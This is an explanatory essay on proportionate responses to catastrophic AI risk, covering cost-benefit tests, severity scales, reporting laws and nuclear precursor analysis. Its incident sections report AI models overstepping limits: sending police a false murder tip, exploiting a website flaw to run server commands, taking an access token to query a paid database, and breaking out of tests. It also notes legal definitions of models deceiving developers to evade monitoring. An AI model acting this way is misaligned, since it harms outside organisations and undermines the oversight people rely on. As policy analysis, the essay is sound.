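# Proportionate preparation, panic and rushed regulation in response to catastrophic AI risk

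## What makes a response to AI risk proportionate

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write software, help with laboratory science and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. Some of their developers think they could also cause a disaster. Governments have to decide how much to do about a danger that has mostly not happened yet. A proportionate response addresses the actual danger, imposes burdens no greater than the risk it removes, and is no harsher than it needs to be. Overreaction is a response more burdensome than the evidence justifies. Dismissal is a failure to respond when the evidence justifies one.

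AI systems improve quickly, but evidence of their effects on society takes time to gather. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, calls this the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, thinks the mismatch in speed is the central problem. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he likened political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello.

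### The dangers in question

Catastrophic risk means the chance of harm on the scale of mass deaths, economic ruin or worse. One way AI could cause such harm is through misuse, when someone uses a capable model to attack computer networks or make a biological weapon. The evidence is stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues describe a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and they report that criminals and state-associated attackers already use such tools. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons. It is hard to tell how much the difficulty of getting and handling materials still holds novices back.

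The other way is loss of control. Bengio and colleagues use the term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it, and they judged that the systems of 2025 were not capable enough for that. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* defines it more loosely, as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous system, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. A system that escapes its limits for a weekend before somebody switches it off could meet RAND's definition but not Bengio and colleagues'. The difference matters when people have to classify real events. For example, *We Are Catastrophically Underreacting to Artificial Intelligence* (Williams, 2026) lists a July 2026 case in which an OpenAI model escaped a test and broke into the systems of the company Hugging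 Face.

Two people can both speak of "catastrophic AI risk" and have very different events in mind. California's 2025 law on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), reproduced in the AI-law archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. These thresholds are far below human extinction, and the $10 trillion loss in the worked example below is ten thousand times the law's property-damage threshold.

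### Four outcomes

Suppose the danger is either real, meaning that a loss L will occur if nobody acts, or not real. Society can either act, at a cost C, or not act.

| | The danger is real | The danger is not real |
|---|---|---|
| **Society acts** | It pays C and avoids some or all of L | False alarm: it pays C for nothing |
| **Society does not act** | Missed alarm: it suffers all of L | It pays nothing |

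The harm done by regulation is easy to underestimate because most of it never appears in a budget. In *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation*, published in 2023 by the Washington think tank CSIS, Michael Frank argued that the wrong regulation would deprive people of benefits such as drugs for rare diseases or progress towards nuclear fusion. He also warned about rules that protect today's leading companies from competitors. The harm from ignoring a real danger is easier to imagine, but it is much harder to put an upper limit on it.

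Nobody knows whether a danger is real when they choose how to respond to it, so a false alarm is not the same as an overreaction. Someone who insures a house that never burns down has still made a sensible decision. Similarly, a government can miss a real danger without having dismissed it, if the evidence at the time was poor.

The table also doesn't distinguish between kinds of action, which range from setting up a small monitoring office to issuing a binding order like the one of June 2026 against two AI models. Preparedness is among the cheaper kinds. It consists of the plans, powers, skills and equipment that people put in place before an emergency so that they can notice and contain it. Frank draws a comparison with asteroids. NASA was spending about $150 million a year to find and track large ones, although the chance of a collision is small.

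### The expected-loss test

To compare measures, it helps to put a probability on the first column. Let p be the chance of the loss over some period if nobody takes the measure, and e the share of that risk which the measure removes. Without the measure, society expects to lose p × L. With it, society expects to lose (1 − e) × p × L and has also paid C. The measure is worth its cost when the second total is the smaller one, which works out to:

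**e × p × L > C**

The p × L part is ordinary risk analysis. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the general formula, in which expected loss equals the probability of an event (p) times the average loss if it occurs (L).

Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of $10 trillion and a measure would remove 20% of the risk (both figures are invented for illustration). If the probability of the catastrophe is 0.1%, the expected loss is $10 billion and the measure is worth up to $2 billion. If the probability is 5%, the expected loss is $500 billion and the measure is worth up to $100 billion. A $1 billion programme of monitoring and emergency planning that reduced the risk by 20% would be worth its cost at either probability. A $50 billion halt to development with the same effect would be worth its cost only at 5%.

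Dividing C by e × L gives the lowest p at which a measure is worth taking, which is 0.05% for the programme and 2.5% for the halt. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 5% can therefore agree on the programme now without settling anything else. They will still reasonably disagree about the halt.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) compares the cost of reducing the risk with the value of the lives that could be saved. The economist Charles Jones starts from Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP) in the face of a mortality risk of around 0.3%. American agencies value a life at roughly $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Jones assumes a one-off 1% risk of extinction over about a decade, half of which spending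 could remove. Under these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year. Because the inputs are guesses, as he admits, he also ran 10 million simulations across a range of values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, with no weight given to future generations.

In a third of those simulations, though, the right amount to spend was zero. It is also zero if the risk is 0.1% and everything else stays at his central values. By his approximation, the first dollar spent yields about three dollars of expected benefit when the risk is 1%, and about thirty cents when it is 0.1%.

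This seems to clash with the example above, where the cheap programme passes easily at 0.1%, but the two differ in e. The example assumes that a billion dollars removes a fifth of the risk, while in Jones's central case it takes a year of national output to remove a quarter of it. Hardly anybody knows which is closer to the truth, and Jones let the effectiveness of spending vary from nothing to almost complete. Most of the public debate is about p, but e deserves at least as much attention.

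The same caution applies to a more dramatic figure from *The Economics of p(doom)*. Growiec and Prettner (2025) calculate that a well-meaning planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid existential risk, even on the AI scientist Yann LeCun's low estimates of that risk. The calculation compares a risky future with one in which a good outcome is certain, so the 10% is the value of complete safety, which no available policy would provide.

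### Where the test strains

Experts do not agree on p, even roughly. Honigsbaum (2026), in *Regulate or die!*, puts the range for AI wiping out humanity at 1 to 50%, depending on whom you ask. President Trump called such fears a hoax, according to CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force," says he won't allow slowdown*. In the worked example, the halt would be worth $20 billion at 1% and $1 trillion at 50%, so whether it passes depends on which expert's estimate is used. Some of the disagreement is less deep than it looks because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, estimates may cover different circumstances or rest on different assumptions about safeguards, misuse and recovery.

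*AI Snake Oil* argues, roughly, that governments should hold off while the probability of an AI catastrophe is uncertain. On this view, the state should not restrict freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and extinction by AI is too unlike anything in the past for history to guide an estimate. Tokson (2024) replies in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* that regulators have acted on climate change and pandemics without exact numbers. He adds that one can estimate the risk in pieces: whether very capable AI arrives, whether its goals diverge from ours, and whether a more capable rival would displace us. Each piece has some imperfect precedent.

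That reply is right that an unknown p can't be treated as zero. Tokson also recommends "maximin", which means picking the policy whose worst outcome is the least bad, whenever there is a nontrivial risk of catastrophe. This is less convincing, because maximin ignores the size of a risk once it counts as nontrivial, so it could favour the $50 billion halt at 0.1% as readily as at 5%. Tokson does let policymakers hold back if they estimate that the lost benefits outweigh the harms, but that is the expected-loss test again. The legal scholar Noam Kolt recommends a milder approach, a cost-benefit analysis that gives extra weight to the worst cases.

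The size of the loss, L, causes a different problem. If human extinction counts as an infinite loss, any measure with any chance of helping passes the test, however expensive, and the test can no longer rank measures against one another. Jones avoids this by counting only people now alive. Adding one future generation of the same size raises his central figure from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%. Some losses are also irreversible, which is a separate reason to keep options open until more is known.

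Finally, a measure can create risks of its own. Suppose the halt pushes development into a country with weaker safeguards, which adds half a percentage point to the chance of an equally large disaster. The extra expected loss is $50 billion. At p = 5% the halt was worth $100 billion and cost $50 billion, so it now only breaks even. Forgone benefits also count against a measure. The legal scholar John McGinnis, quoted in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), sees "an overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risks now, because it would hold back extraordinary gains. Whether he is right depends on how large those gains are and how much of them a given rule would delay. A reporting duty would delay far less than a halt.

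### The legal version

Courts in Germany, Canada and the European Union, among others, already use versions of a proportionality test to review measures that restrict people's rights. A measure must be suitable, meaning that it helps achieve a legitimate aim. It must be necessary, meaning that no milder measure would work equally well. And it must be balanced, meaning that its burden is not out of proportion to its benefit.

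Suitability requires e to be greater than zero, and balance resembles the comparison of e × p × L with C. Necessity adds a comparison with less harsh measures, which the formula lacks. At p = 5%, both the programme and the halt pass the expected-loss test. But if they remove the same fifth of the risk, the halt is unnecessary because the programme does so for a fiftieth of the price. If instead the halt removes a fifth of whatever risk the programme leaves behind, it adds $80 billion of value for $50 billion and may pass the necessity test. So a government that proposes the harsher measure has to know how much of the risk it would remove is already removed by the milder one.

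International environmental law contains something close to the necessity requirement. Under the Rio Declaration, scientific uncertainty does not excuse states from taking "cost-effective measures" against irreversible damage. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein likewise recommends that regulators facing a possible catastrophe choose the least costly means to their ends. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* usefully distinguishes this from cost-benefit analysis, since looking for the cheapest way to reach a goal assumes that the goal is worth reaching. The courts' test also differs from the economist's because it takes into account who pays. A $50 billion burden on a few companies and their users raises questions of rights that the total cost does not reflect.

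### Three positions

Three broad positions run through the argument of late 2026:

- **Existing law suffices until harm is shown.** Trump, as Ma (2026) reported in *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods to justice system*, pointed to the existing justice system, and Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, wants to rely chiefly on current law, modified where necessary.
- **Prepare steadily now.** RAND makes the case for emergency response plans, and a contributor to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* on loss of control prefers systematic monitoring to a rushed intervention in the middle of a crisis.
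- **Restrict development now.** Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for a slowdown in September 2026, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, while more than 1,000 AI workers petitioned the US government, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026).

Some people's views do not fit a single position. Lind cites Lina Khan, the former head of the Federal Trade Commission, in support of the first position, but in the post he quotes, she wants new efforts alongside enforcement of existing law. Joe Buccino, a retired army officer who wrote in RealClearWorld that panic about AI helps no one, wants existing agencies to do the work, but he also wants mandatory testing of high-risk systems before the federal government buys them.

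Each position rests on different assumptions. Relying on existing law makes sense if p is small, or if the threat of lawsuits and prosecution already makes developers careful. That threat weakens as L grows, since no company could pay for a $10 trillion loss. Restricting development now makes sense only if p is several percent or a halt would remove far more than a fifth of the risk. Amodei does think the danger is close, and has warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet within as little as six months. Steady preparation requires the least agreement about p, but at p = 0.1%, the $1 billion programme still has to remove a tenth of the risk to pay for itself.

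## Rating how severe an AI incident was

The expected-loss test takes the size of a loss as given. After a real event, someone has to estimate it, usually within days and before many of the facts are known. The estimate may oblige a company to report to a regulator, prompt a government to warn neighbouring countries, or help newspaper readers decide whether to worry. "Severity" can mean how bad an event was or how bad it could have been, and people who disagree about an AI incident are often using the word in different senses.

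### Scales for reactors and asteroids

The nuclear industry has had a public severity scale since 1990, when the International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency convened experts to design one. The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) runs from 0, for events without safety significance, to 7. Levels 1 to 3 are "incidents" and levels 4 to 7 are "accidents". The designers aimed to make each level about ten times as severe as the one below. Chernobyl is rated 7, Three Mile Island is rated 5, and an event that kills one person through radiation is rated 4.

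The IAEA's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) tells raters to rate an event separately for harm to people and the environment, for damage to the barriers that hold radioactive material in, and for weakened "defence in depth", meaning the layers of safeguards that stop one failure from becoming an accident. The highest of the three ratings becomes the event's overall rating. A reactor core that melts inside an intact containment building can therefore rate high even if nobody outside is hurt.

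Most nuclear events involve a failure of equipment or procedures and have no consequences. If raters looked only at actual harm, these events would all get a 0 on the scale. So raters also ask how many safeguards still worked, and what would have happened if none had. An event without actual consequences can reach Level 3 at most, and only at a site where the failure of every safeguard could cause a major accident. Raters can add one level if a single cause disabled several safeguards, or if poor procedures or a poor safety culture contributed.

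Raters judge the largest nuclear accidents by the amount of radioactive material released, not the doses people received, because a well-run evacuation lowers the doses without making the accident any smaller. The same reasoning applies to AI. If a company's security team stops an AI agent's break-in within an hour, the damage may be trivial even though the failure that let the agent loose was serious.

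INES would need changes before it could be used for AI. It excludes malicious acts, so it would not cover misuse of AI. The IAEA also warns against using it to decide on emergency action, so response plans need their own triggers. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, doesn't require plant operators to rate events on it, though the NRC does send the IAEA ratings for events at Level 2 and above.

Unlike INES, which rates events that have already happened, the Torino scale rates possible asteroid impacts that will probably never happen. The Planetary Society's *How astronomers rank dangerous asteroids (and what that means for you)* explains that the scale runs from 0 to 10 and combines an object's chance of hitting Earth with the energy of the impact. The top three levels are for collisions that are certain to happen, and differ only in whether the impact is large enough to destroy a city, devastate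 a region or threaten civilisation. The asteroid 2024 YR4 reached Level 3, and according to the Florida broadcaster WOKV no object has ever rated above 4.

The scale rightly combines probability and consequence, since neither means much to the public alone, but its first years went badly. Richard Binzel, who created it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1999, said in *Impact risk scale revised* (Adler, 2005) that warnings of very unlikely impacts had frightened people, which was "the opposite of what was intended". NASA's Donald Yeomans complained that the public saw the agency predict an impact one day and withdraw the prediction the next. Astronomers reworded the scale in 2005. Level 2, which had meant an object "meriting concern", now meant one that astronomers should watch and the public could ignore. The new wording called for public attention only when an object had more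 than a 1-in-100 chance of a regionally damaging impact within a decade.

The astronomer Brian Marsden thought this didn't fix the scale's real fault, which is that it ignores how uncertain an orbit is. He proposed dividing the time astronomers have tracked an object by the time until its first possible impact, and ignoring any object that scores below 0.01. An object tracked for a month, with a possible impact 25 years away, scores about 0.003 and would be ignored. Marsden's criticism also applies to published probabilities of AI disasters, which are much less certain than an orbit. Further observation nearly always rules out an asteroid impact, but another year of watching AI systems may not make those probabilities any more certain.

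### What the AI rules count

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has the broadest definitions. Its 2024 paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* counts an event as an AI incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm can be injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to an incident is an "AI hazard". These definitions help countries keep comparable records but don't require anyone to report anything.

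The laws that do impose a duty are narrower:

| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act**, high-risk systems | A "serious incident": death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure |
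| **California's SB 53** | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| **New York's RAISE Act** | A safety incident involving a frontier model, on terms close to California's | 72 hours |

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Article 55 separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report them "without undue delay". New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

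The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require harm: tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or injury, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

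Under this definition, a developer whose frontier model weights were stolen would therefore have no duty to report the theft until someone was hurt or killed. A warning would then come too late to prevent that harm.

The deadlines in all three laws are counted from when the developer learns of the incident, so they don't limit how long the developer may take to notice it.

### Ten incidents and eight criteria

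Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, asked whether criteria like these would catch the incidents that matter. They drew up a set of their own, borrowing from AI law and from the rules for epidemics, finance, aviation and nuclear accidents. Their framework has three possible results. "Escalate" means that an incident needs international coordination, "alert" means that other countries should get information or help, and "discard" means that no international response is necessary. An assessor works through eight criteria in order:

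1. **Causation:** did AI help cause the event?
2. **Scope:** does existing law exclude it, as it may for military uses?
3. **Immediate escalation:** did a model assist with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone take its weights, or did its developer lose control of it? If so, the incident escalates whether or not anyone has come to harm.
4. **Pattern:** does it share a root cause with earlier incidents? If so, the assessor rates them together.
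5. **Harm:** what kind of harm occurred, and did it reach Level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)?
6. **Spread:** does containing it take more than one country?
7. **Irreversibility:** does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. **Near miss:** did a narrow escape reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

They then applied the list to ten documented incidents, noting which items each one would have triggered and on what evidence, and varied the details to see when the result would change. Five of the ten would have been escalated. One was a cyber-espionage campaign in which a group linked to China used Anthropic's Claude Code. Two were Russian operations, one to spread fake news and the other to plant propaganda in AI training data. The others were the large number of non-consensual sexual images that users made with the chatbot Grok, and psychological harm among chatbot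 users.

Two incidents were classified as alerts. In the first, security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in less than three minutes and obtained 1.5 million access tokens. The actual harm was rated 2 or 3 out of 5, but a malicious intruder could have raised it to 4 or 5. In the second, a coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution.

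The framework rates severity only for events that pass its first two steps, so it can exclude serious ones. It excluded an alleged ricin plot in India because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part, and the Israeli army's reported use of AI to select targets because its rules don't cover military uses. It also excluded OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting, because the AI system might have helped to detect the danger but didn't cause it.

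### Four ways to miss an incident

Gomez and colleagues trace the gaps in current law to four features of its design. The first is **waiting for confirmed harm**. A developer may see that its model has helped someone with a weapon, or that its weights have gone, without any means of seeing what happens next. Public health has a better rule. Under the World Health Organization's regulations, a single case of smallpox obliges a country to notify, however few people are ill. The paper would extend this approach to AI events where there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the cause and the result. (For stolen weights it quotes the whistleblower chapter of SB 53, where property damage also counts. The definition behind the reporting duty is stricter and mentions only death and injury.)

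**Judging incidents one at a time** is the second problem. At the peak, Grok's users were making about 6,700 of the images an hour. Each image might rate only 2 or 3 for severity, so a system that rates them separately would never reach 4. European financial firms already have to combine computer incidents that share a root cause.

The third is **wording that nobody can test**. The EU's definition includes the "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". To apply that to a log file, an engineer would have to know every such obligation and what a violation of each would look like in the data. California's 50-casualty and $1 billion thresholds for catastrophic risk are clear, but so high that a breach that harms 10,000 users can fall well short of both. The EU's rules for financial firms use clear but lower thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients,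 24 hours of disruption or €100,000 in losses.

The last is **treating a continuing harm as one event**. OpenAI reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. This harm has no start date, so it would trigger a rule either permanently or never, depending on whether the rule counts it. Gomez and colleagues suggest handling it as banks handle fraud. Banks accept that some fraud will always occur, measure its normal level and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. This seems right, for a reason the paper doesn't give. OpenAI's figure covers people who show warning signs from any cause, and some of them would have been ill without a chatbot, so a sudden rise would be better evidence about the product's effects than the total is. But no common baseline exists yet, because developers measure different things and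 publish figures only occasionally.

The ten cases are enough to show that a blind spot exists, since one clear miss would show that, but they can't show how often incidents are missed. The authors acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some of the cases differently. The cases are also not fully independent, because the two Russian ones share an entry in the AI Incident Database. The walkthrough tested the authors' own framework, and the paper's claims about the EU and California come from comparing the legal texts, as they stood in April 2026, with the walkthrough's findings.

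The scale also has no rule for adding up scores from different categories of harm. According to the paper, the Grok images and the psychological harm escalated because their combined severity was high enough, though neither reached Level 4 in any single category. Both got a 3 in several categories. So two of the five escalations depended on the assessors' judgment that the total was severe enough. They were probably right, but a company that wanted to avoid reporting could have used the same scale to conclude the opposite.

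### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through an automated exercise in which it invented and carried out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. The model filled in and sent the page's tip form, leaving the name and contact fields blank. It wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, though the page didn't describe a perpetrator. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts that the model's instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not sending forms.

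The tip went to spam and never reached an investigator. Anthropic found it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, or 8 October by its own account. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they also told reporters that unsolved cases "involve real victims, grieving families". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says the cases the company found had "minimal real-world impact".

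These two verdicts are compatible. Anthropic was describing the actual consequences of everything in its report, and the police were describing how long one failure had gone unnoticed. The same tip comes out differently depending on the scale:

| Scale | Likely result for the tip |
|---|---|
| INES, by analogy | Level 1, or 2 if raters add a level for the gap in the instructions |
| Torino | No rating, since it rates forecasts |
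| OECD | A hazard; an incident only if a little wasted police time counts as harm |
| EU AI Act | Not a serious incident |
| California's SB 53 | Not a critical safety incident: no injury, and the model deceived the police and not its developer |
| Gomez and colleagues | Probably an alert, as a near miss that exposed a weakness other systems may share |

INES gives the most informative rating because it covers each safeguard separately. The instructions had a gap and Anthropic's monitoring missed the event for 72 days, but the spam filter worked. The rating stays low because, even if every safeguard had failed, the result would probably have been wasted detective work or, at worst, an innocent person under suspicion. Estimating what the same fault might have done on a more sensitive website is a separate and harder task.

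The laws would have done little to shorten the delay. Anthropic told the police nine days after it found the tip, which would have met California's 15-day limit, had it applied. New York's 72-hour limit would have saved about six days. Another 72 days had already passed before any legal deadline would have started to run.

The report also described something more serious than the tip. Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, couldn't reach a scientific tool on a university's website, so it found a flaw in the site's software and used it to run commands on the server. Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried a database without paying the fee. Some of the affected websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring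 caught such behaviour. By INES's logic, running commands on someone else's server should rate above submitting a form that landed in a spam folder, because the model got through an outside organisation's defences. The murder tip got the headlines, and a scale that people knew and trusted might have changed that, though probably not by much.

Anthropic rates incidents by what they reveal about the model. It rated the October cases well below four earlier ones, in which Claude models had broken into outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. It did not consider even those extreme, pointing out that the models had kept to the exercise they were given, had acted alone and had not tried to hide anything. For someone worried about loss of control, what an incident reveals about the model is arguably the most important aspect of severity, but neither INES nor the laws take much account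 of it. Rating it also depends on how the developer interprets its own transcripts. Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce, quoted in Bot Mutiny, welcomed the disclosure and said that it showed the need for independent verification.

### Too many reports

Lowering thresholds that are too high would catch more incidents, but it can also produce more false alarms. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarises a December 2025 meeting of 36 experts in London, warns that broad definitions can create "excessive noise". People who receive too many false alarms stop reacting to them.

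Anthropic's search for break-ins began with about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents. Its selection method had left out some tests with internet access, and a fourth incident turned up among those in August. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million. A second pass, by Claude, found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

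That is one real incident for every 2.3 million flags. A person who spent one minute on each flag would need about 85 working years to review them all. Anthropic could manage because it used an AI system to read them, which is awkward because the system was reviewing the conduct of models from its own family. A state emergency office that received even a thousandth of those flags would have 9,200 reports to review.

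The older systems set one threshold for recording an event and a higher one for telling others about it. INES countries are supposed to notify one another of events at Level 2 and above, within 24 hours if possible, while most Level 1 events stay in national files. California's Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers and may review reports from the public. The Future Society would make reporting compulsory for severe incidents and voluntary for near misses. The weakness of voluntary reporting is that developers are often the only ones who can see a near miss, and, as Gomez and colleagues observe, they have the least incentive to report it.

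Grouping reports by root cause looks more promising, since it gives regulators less to read and catches harms that are small individually. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in tests built by the same outside partner, after a configuration error connected the models to the open internet. One report about that error would have been more useful to a regulator than four about the break-ins.

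## What a near miss says about the chance of a catastrophe

Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by counting past ones, because there haven't been any. The American nuclear industry had a similar problem in the 1970s. Its reactors had not run long enough to show whether severe accidents were rare or just hadn't happened yet. But the reactors had already had thousands of smaller failures, and engineers found a way to learn from those.

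### From a failed part to a probability

In 1978 a review committee advised the NRC to analyse such failures with the mathematics it already used to predict accidents. The following March, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and that summer the NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. A precursor is an event that could have been an early step towards core damage. For each one, analysts estimate the chance that the remaining barriers would also have failed, given what did fail.

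Nuclear accident precursor assessments are based on the reports that plants must file when safety equipment fails. Sattison (2004) explains in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* that plants file nearly all of these reports, because every plant has a resident NRC inspector and the penalties for not complying are severe.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the method. A contractor screens the reports and discards about 85% of them. For the rest, analysts use a computer model of the plant, built around event trees. An event tree starts with a disturbance, such as a power cut, and branches at each safety system, which either works or fails. The analysts mark everything that failed in the actual event as failed, leave the other systems at their normal failure rates, and allow for repairs the operators might have made. Then they add up the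 probabilities of all the branches that end in core damage. If there was a fault but no disturbance, as when a backup generator is found to have been broken for a month, they calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage during that month.

An event counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. Some events have come much closer than that:

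| Event | What happened | Chance of core damage |
|---|---|---|
| **Browns Ferry 1**, 1975 | An engineer looking for air leaks with a candle started a cable fire, and the unit lost all its emergency core cooling | 40% |
| **Rancho Seco**, 1978 | Faulty instruments showed enough water in a steam generator that was boiling dry | 30% |
| **Three Mile Island 2**, 1978 | Steam relief valves failed to close properly after a shutdown | 0.6% |
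| **Davis-Besse**, 2002 | Inspectors found damage to the reactor vessel's lid, along with faults in the emergency cooling | 0.6% |

The Three Mile Island event in the table happened at the same reactor as the 1979 accident, eleven months earlier. At Davis-Besse in 1977, a relief valve stuck open in an event that scored only 0.1%. A valve with the same function stuck open in the Three Mile Island accident. The programme calculated these scores later, so nobody had them at the time. Even events with low scores matter, because the 1970s produced dozens that scored 0.1% or more, and together they made it fairly likely that one of them would end in core damage.

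The simplest way to get an accident rate from such scores is to add them up and divide by the number of reactor-years (one reactor running for one year). This gives a figure even for a period without accidents. For 1969 to 1979, Sattison reports, analysts found 169 precursors and estimated 2.3 severe accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. For 1980 and 1981, the estimate was 0.16. With 100 reactors running, the first rate would mean a severe accident about every four years, and the second about every sixty. The United States has had none since 1979, which fits the second rate much better. Sattison warns against inferring longer trends from the results, because analysts kept changing their models and selection rules.

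The scores also show that a plain count of incidents can be misleading. The *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists 74 precursors in ten years, two of which carried about 65% of the total risk.

### When barriers fail together

Suppose three barriers stand between a fault and a disaster, and they fail 10%, 20% and 5% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is

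**0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 0.1%.**

Now suppose that whatever defeats one barrier also weakens the next. The second fails half the time once the first has failed, and the third fails half the time once both of the others have. The chance becomes

**0.10 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.025, or 2.5%.**

Disaster is 25 times as likely when the barriers are linked, even though the first barrier is as reliable as before. A near miss in which only the first barrier failed would have had a 1% chance of becoming a disaster if the barriers were independent and a 25% chance if they were linked, but it would look equally harmless from the outside in both cases.

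Browns Ferry scored so high because one fire disabled several safety systems at once. Sattison attributes the lower accident rate after 1979 partly to weaker links between failures, along with more reliable systems and extra protection.

Barriers can also be missing at the same time because somebody has switched them off, so NRC analysts check whether a failure overlapped with maintenance elsewhere in the plant. At the Brunswick plant in 1979, one emergency cooling system stopped after a shutdown while another was out for maintenance, and the event scored 0.3%.

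### How far one event should move an estimate

A precursor score is the chance that a certain kind of event ends in disaster. Calculating the yearly risk also requires knowing how often such events happen. When the record is short, estimating that frequency means combining the latest year's data with prior beliefs about it.

The standard tool is the Gamma–Poisson model. It assumes that events occur independently, at some constant average rate per year, λ, which nobody knows exactly. A Gamma distribution describes the starting belief about λ, with a density proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ). It has an average of a/b and behaves like a memory of a events in b years. If k more events occur over t more years, the new belief is another Gamma distribution, and its average is:

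**(a + k) / (b + t)**

Here is what one more year does to two people who both start with a rate of 0.1 a year:

| Starting belief | After a year with one event | After a year with none |
|---|---|---|
| **Weakly held:** 1 event in 10 years | 2/11 = 0.18 | 1/11 = 0.091 |
| **Firmly held:** 10 events in 100 years | 11/101 = 0.109 | 10/101 = 0.099 |

One event nearly doubles the first person's estimate and barely changes the second's. The first person would need nine years without another event to get back to 0.1. So if an incident alarms one person and doesn't worry another, both may be reasoning correctly from different amounts of evidence.

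Suppose the first barrier fails 0.18 times a year. The risk of catastrophe is then about 0.18% a year if the other barriers are independent, and about 4.5% if they are linked. In the earlier worked example, taken over one year, the $1 billion programme is worth its cost at either risk, but the $50 billion halt is worth it only at 4.5%. The new event less than doubled the estimated risk, while assuming that the barriers are linked raises it by a factor of 25. After an incident, finding out which barriers failed together is usually more useful than arguing about whether such incidents are becoming more common.

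The model assumes a constant rate and independent events, which fits AI poorly. The rate is unlikely to be constant when developers replace their systems every few months, so older years should count for less. Events may not be independent either, as with Anthropic's four break-ins, which shared one configuration error. Someone with the weakly held belief would raise their estimate to 0.45 if they counted the break-ins as four events in a year, but only to 0.18 if they counted them as one.

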